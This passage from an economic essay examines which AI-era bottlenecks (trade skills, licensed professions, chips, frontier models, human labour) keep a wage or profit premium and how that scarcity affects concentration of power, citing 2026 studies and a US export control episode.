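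| Occupation | May 2019 | May 2024 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $56,200 | $62,400 | 11% |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | $55,200 | $63,000 | 14% |
| Power line workers | $72,500 | $92,600 | 28% |
| All workers | $39,800 | $49,500 | 24% |

Consumer prices rose about 23 percent over the same five years, so the median electrician's real pay fell. Plumbers are the best comparison because their training takes about as long, and electricians went from earning slightly more than plumbers to slightly less. Line workers did better than electricians, but only a little better than workers in general.

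National median pay can hide high pay and overtime on a few large building sites, and a wave of new apprentices would lower it even if experienced electricians were getting large raises. The figures also stop before most of the 2025 and 2026 boom in data centre construction. A premium may have appeared since then, most likely for line workers and for electricians with experience of high-voltage equipment.

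If one has, it would probably take 5 to 10 years to halve, because apprenticeship programmes would have to expand and the new apprentices would then have to finish training. It could disappear sooner if AI companies stopped building, as petroleum engineers' job prospects did when the oil price crashed. New data centres may also need less of this work per megawatt than old buildings do, because manufacturers can assemble and test much of the electrical equipment in a factory. Robots could also work far more easily in that factory than in a renovated house.

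### Slow training, learnable work and legal protection

A role is most likely to keep its premium when newcomers take years to train, the work is hard for AI to learn, and the law or customers' preferences keep machines out.

| Role | Time to train | How much of the work AI can learn | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | Five years or more, less for strong engineers | A lot, and rising fast | Almost none |
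| Programmer | Months to four years | Most coding, less of the planning | Almost none |
| Electrician | Four to five years | Little so far | Licences in most places |
| Line worker | Three to four years | Little so far | Safety rules |
| Doctor | Eleven years or more in the United States | Much of diagnosis and paperwork | Strict licences and patients' trust |
| Childcare worker | Weeks to months | Little that parents would accept | Strong preference |

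Doctors are the only group in the table with all of these advantages to some degree. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. He thinks this is because they do much more than read scans. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car does the whole job.

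The law also keeps doctors scarce directly. In 1997 Congress capped the number of hospital training posts funded by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and has raised the cap only slightly since. This kind of scarcity resembles sole-supplier control, except that a profession holds the right instead of a company.

Imas mentions similar protection for lawyers, since clients need someone licensed and accountable for the advice. Trammell thinks such rules are temporary, because political systems have changed many times and those that use AI well will tend to outcompete the others. That may be true over a century, but professions are good at defending their licences, so most of the rules will probably survive the next ten or twenty years.

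A licence protects a profession's right to sign off on work, but not the number of people needed to do it. If AI let each doctor treat three times as many patients, a country would need a third as many doctors for the same amount of care. Unless patients wanted much more treatment, doctors' wage premium could shrink without any change in the law.

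## What would lasting or fading bottlenecks mean for the concentration of power?

The effect on power depends mostly on who controls the scarce input. When a few companies control it, a lasting shortage concentrates power, and power spreads out when the shortage ends. When millions of people own it, as with human labour, the end of scarcity can concentrate power, because governments and employers have less reason to share money and influence with people they no longer need. Both could happen in the same decades.

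The owner of a bottleneck gains power over other people when it can refuse to supply something they can't do without, or when it earns enough to influence governments. A premium does not always bring such power. A famous singer, for example, earns a large premium but can't force anyone to do much.

| | Scarcity lasts | Scarcity fades |
|---|---|---|
| Few owners | Power concentrates. Example: the most advanced AI chips | Power spreads to customers and rivals. Example: AI models that others have caught up with |
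| Many owners | Power stays spread out. Example: human labour, while some necessary work needs people | Power can concentrate in the owners of whatever is still scarce. Example: human labour, if machines learn all necessary work |

"Owners" here means the people who decide what happens to the input. Many people hold Nvidia shares through pension funds, but Nvidia's managers decide which customers get chips first. Norway's oil money, by contrast, is held in a single state fund worth over $300,000 per Norwegian, but voters choose the government that controls it.

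### Few owners and lasting scarcity

Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each have an advantage that rivals can't copy just by building another factory (see section eight), and similar premiums have lasted for decades. Some economists expect AI models to end up with few owners too. Training a leading model costs a lot and each extra use costs little, so a developer needs many customers to recover its costs. Spending on compute for the leading models roughly tripled each year in the decade or so up to 2024.

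Suppose that AI developers together earn $40 billion a year before training costs, and that each must spend $4 billion a year on training to stay competitive. The market can support ten developers. If earnings double every year while training costs triple, it can support fewer than three after three years. If earnings triple too, it can still support ten. The argument depends on whether earnings keep up with training costs, and nobody knows whether they will.

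Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that this concentration is built into the technology. Developers improve models mainly by adding compute and data, which favours companies that already have both, and each success pays for the next round. If so, more competition between today's companies would not remove the tendency toward concentration. But the argument holds only if adding compute remains the best way to improve models. A cheaper method would let smaller developers compete again.

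Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that buys its AI from a single foreign supplier, which charges each business a fixed access fee and a usage fee. The usage fee raises consumer prices, and the access fee reduces the number of businesses because each one needs enough sales to cover it.

The second effect is that access fees reduce the number of businesses a market can support. Suppose each business charges 25 percent more than its running costs, and setting up costs $1 million. It then needs sales of $5 million to break even. An access fee of another $1 million raises that to $10 million. If customers spend $1 billion in total, the market can support 100 businesses instead of 200. The fees also leave the country, so customers will probably have less to spend.

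Capping one of a supplier's two fees achieves little, because the supplier raises the other. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government would have to regulate both fees and also help displaced workers into jobs where they are productive.

Workers replaced by cheap AI can lose twice, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". They lose their jobs and move into other work, where the extra job seekers lower wages. If AI has become cheap enough to replace both skilled and unskilled workers, a price rise can shrink the businesses that use it and remove some of the remaining unskilled jobs, even though a higher price gives employers more reason to hire people back.

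All of this is theory, and the assumption of a single supplier fits advanced chips better than AI models, which several companies sell. The model can also apply to the countries where AI companies are based, if the companies' profits go to a few shareholders who spend little of the money at home.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how control of the market could turn into political control. In its scenario, governments want growth and fear falling behind rivals, so they exempt AI companies from many ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up businesses in energy, transport and other industries. Governments then draw the companies into the security services because the technology has military uses. A company could then cripple a country, or a firm it dislikes, by cutting off access.

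Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome and does not estimate its probability. The sequence also depends on how hard and expensive it is for competitors to catch up with the best models, which can be checked.

### Few owners and fading scarcity

Competitors are catching up within months. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. For each of these open-weight models, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

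Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, so the private results are probably a better guide to ability. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. The real gap is therefore probably longer than three months, but these figures make a year or two of secure control look unlikely.

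Competition affects prices. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported in October that Moonshot's model cost half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on a widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can offer the same model for less than Moonshot charges.

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, expects profits to go to the owners of trusted models rather than the owners of chips. Many companies can rent out similar chips, so competition removes the profit on compute. The owner of a trusted model can keep charging more than it costs to run. The simulation sets this markup at a quarter of the value that AI and office workers produce together, or about an eighth of the whole economy's output. Wossnig calls the figure illustrative and says the profit does not exist yet, because the leading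 developers are losing money.

So far the evidence favours the opposite view. In 2026 the makers of chips and memory earned very large profits, and competitors copied models faster than any other part of AI. But this could change. Memory will probably become cheaper by about 2030, and customers may stay with a developer they trust even when a free model is nearly as good. A developer could also keep a small lead for years, as Samsung did in memory chips, by releasing a better model every few months.

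Publishing a model's weights spreads control of it only to those who can get the compute to run it. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. The company still planned to publish the weights, which would let other companies run the model on their own chips.

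When new factories end the memory shortage, the few companies that buy most of the memory will benefit first. Whether the savings reach anyone else depends on how hard those companies compete with each other. Ending one bottleneck therefore spreads power widely only if the next bottleneck has many owners or is easy to get around.

Spreading control also carries a risk, because criminals and hostile governments can download open model weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. A government that wants to limit the model's use then has to find another chokepoint, and chips are the obvious candidate.

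### Governments can hold a bottleneck too

The US government did not own Anthropic's models or the chips they ran on, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

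A senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had led to export controls on its latest AI models (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) calls the controls "unprecedented". By late June the government had partly lifted the ban and was deciding which companies could use the models, and OpenAI had agreed to let the government screen users of a new OpenAI model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). The government lifted the remaining controls nearly three weeks after the order, once Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards.

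*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* treats the lifting of the ban as a sign that a government can't keep a model off the market for long when similar ones are available elsewhere. This is plausible, but the government also got something in return for lifting the ban. It had influence over OpenAI too, and so over some of the obvious substitutes.

Raschka's figures suggest that foreign users might have waited about five months for a substitute outside American control. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Kimi K3, which arrived in July, was still about three months behind the best closed models. The first open-weight model in Raschka's comparison to beat Fable 5's score was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November. A three-week ban was therefore too short for open models to catch up, but a five-month ban would have lost much of its effect.

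The government kept some of this power after lifting the ban. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) describes a framework for reviewing new models. The administration had not published the framework by October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped American companies from sharing models with other governments.

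Whether such control concentrates power depends on the limits on the government. If courts and elections constrain the government, it can stop a company from abusing its position. Without those limits, the same powers could help one group control the leading AI companies at once.

### Many owners and lasting scarcity

Human labour is the most widely owned scarce input, because almost every adult can supply some of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that wages have made up about 60 percent of American income for more than a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. It argues that this dependence on ordinary people keeps economies and governments roughly in line with what people want, often without anyone planning it.

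Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks, and any of them can refuse an order. Employers need staff, who can strike or leave. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical argument that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. They say that investment in public education and the rule of law under authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later.

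If some necessary work always needs people, this leverage should survive. In Jones and Tonetti's model, described in section ten, workers eventually receive all income even if only 3 percent of tasks still need people. That income would be spread widely, since anyone could move into the remaining work.

But being needed doesn't guarantee power. Annual contracts stopped cotton pickers in the American South from using their leverage at harvest time, and childcare workers earn little although parents depend on them. A large group can use its leverage only if its members can refuse to work, and they usually need the vote or the right to organize for their refusal to have much effect. Licensed professions do better because a small group can act together, but doctors' leverage does little for anyone else.

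### When people stop being needed

Kulveit and colleagues expect human influence to shrink if AI does most work better and more cheaply, even if nobody plans it. Companies would replace staff to keep up with competitors, and governments would do the same to keep up with rival countries. People would earn less and so have less influence over what companies produce. Governments would collect more tax from AI and less from wages, so they would have less reason to invest in education or listen to voters. Automated police and armies would remove another check, because machines wouldn't refuse orders out of sympathy for protesters.

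The effects could also reinforce each other, since companies that gain from automation could spend part of the profit lobbying against rules that would slow it. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a convincing plan to stop the process.

They also worry that power could pass from people in general to AI systems that nobody effectively controls. That is not quite power concentration in the sense used here, since no small group of people would end up in charge. But the early stages would look much the same, because the owners of AI would gain from replacing everyone else.

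The change might begin with taxes. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, the government receives about a third of what it costs to employ someone, according to a figure Wossnig uses. A job that costs the employer $90,000 a year therefore brings in about $30,000 of tax. If AI does the same job for $30,000, the employer saves $60,000, and a 25 percent tax on that extra profit raises $15,000, about half of what the government received before. If competition forces the employer to cut its prices, this tax raises even less.

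A country that imports AI has a harder problem, because the $30,000 leaves as a fee to a foreign company. In Wossnig's simulation, taxes on company profits, robots or AI usage largely miss this money, but a tax on the supplier's local sales, or on the fee as it crosses the border, reaches it.

Kulveit and colleagues use countries that live on oil as an example of governments that depend less on their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers facing a credible threat of revolt build welfare states, as Oman's did. Automated security forces could make that threat much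 less credible.

Norway is the best counterexample. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its people have benefited a great deal. Researchers have found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. So losing the need for workers may be most dangerous where institutions are already weak.

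AI differs from oil in ways that make this less reassuring. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and its oil will eventually run out, which gives it a reason to develop other industries. If AI could also do government work, a government's only reason to listen to its citizens might be that the law requires it.

The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they combine uninterrupted technical progress with a slow loss of human influence. If progress stalls before AI can do all the necessary work, people will still be needed. A slow transition would also give voters time to respond while they still have leverage, although they would lose a little of it with each year of delay.

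Carvalho expects elites to undo public education and other twentieth-century reforms once they no longer depend on workers. Unlike the risk that leading companies buy up the economy, this risk does not depend on how far ahead those companies are. Open-weight models would not prevent it and might speed it up by making automation cheaper.

Cheap chips could also lower wages. In Restrepo's model from section ten, the price of compute sets a ceiling on wages. For a job that takes ten H100s, that ceiling would drop from about $30 an hour to $13.50 if the chip shortage ended and rents fell to the estimated cost of providing the chips. People whose work the chips could do would lose their scarcity premium along with Nvidia and the cloud companies.

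People could still live well in such an economy, since goods would be cheap. But those who owned no land, shares or other scarce property would depend on whatever governments chose to give them. Giving everyone a share of whatever stays scarce would protect them better, although in Song's model, described in section two, owning compute brings little once its rent disappears.

### Can a short shortage give a lasting advantage?

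It can if the owner uses the shortage to get something that lasts. The simplest way is to reinvest the profit. If a premium fades at a steady rate, the owner collects in total:

total premium = yearly premium at the peak × half-life ÷ 0.69

The table assumes a peak premium of $100 billion a year and an owner that invests all of it at a 5 percent return. It leaves out taxes and the interest earned while the premium fades.

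| Half-life of the premium | Total collected | Lasting income from it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $433 billion | $22 billion a year |
| 10 years | $1,443 billion | $72 billion a year |
| 20 years | $2,885 billion | $144 billion a year |

Even if a bottleneck's premium halves every three years, an owner who invests the premium in shares or buildings at a 5 percent return can keep about a fifth of the peak income permanently. That makes the owner rich, but it does not let the owner cut anyone off from a scarce input. The money brings power mainly if the owner uses it to buy another bottleneck.

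AT&T extended its control by buying up rival telephone companies, and kept it for about ninety years after Bell's main patents expired. Boulton and Watt did not extend theirs, and their income from Cornwall ended before their patent did. The hand-loom weavers had even less to build on, since their only asset was a skill that machines made worthless.

In Wossnig's simulation, foreign owners of AI keep reinvesting in the importing country and end up with about 70 percent of its capital, or nearly all of it if their markup grows as automation spreads. This takes hundreds of simulated periods and assumes that the markup never fades, so these shares are upper limits for a brief shortage. If AI developers' advantage lasts only months, they would have to acquire other assets much faster to reach similar shares.

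Military use could have a lasting effect even sooner. METR found that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer 93 days ahead can automate software tasks about 1.8 times as long as its nearest follower can, and a developer 177 days ahead can automate tasks about three times as long. The faster AI improves, the larger the advantage a lead of a given length provides.

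For most customers that difference is minor. It could matter much more in a cyberattack or a coup, where the winner may get to set the rules afterwards and a rival who catches up three months later may be too late. No bottleneck in the earlier sections produced an outcome like this, so the case for it rests on reasoning about AI rather than on precedent. A good model would also not be enough, because soldiers, weapons and access to other people's systems are bottlenecks too. Carvalho, and Kulveit and colleagues, worry partly because AI might loosen these limits.

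The military can also protect a company by lobbying for it, as the Defense Department did for AT&T in the 1950s. AI companies that become essential to defence could expect similar support.

Laws are the third way a shortage can have lasting effects. For example, a cap on the number of hospital training posts that Medicare funds has helped keep American doctors scarce since 1997. A rule that AI companies obtain while their technology is scarce and governments fear falling behind could last just as long. Safety rules could have a similar effect by accident if only the largest companies can afford to follow them, although weak rules would also carry risks.

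Laws can also work against the owner of a bottleneck, as they did with the electric holding companies, but breaking those companies up took about twenty years. The American framework for reviewing AI models could come to help bottleneck owners or work against them. Its terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it favours the companies already inside it, or whether it would end once open-weight models caught up.
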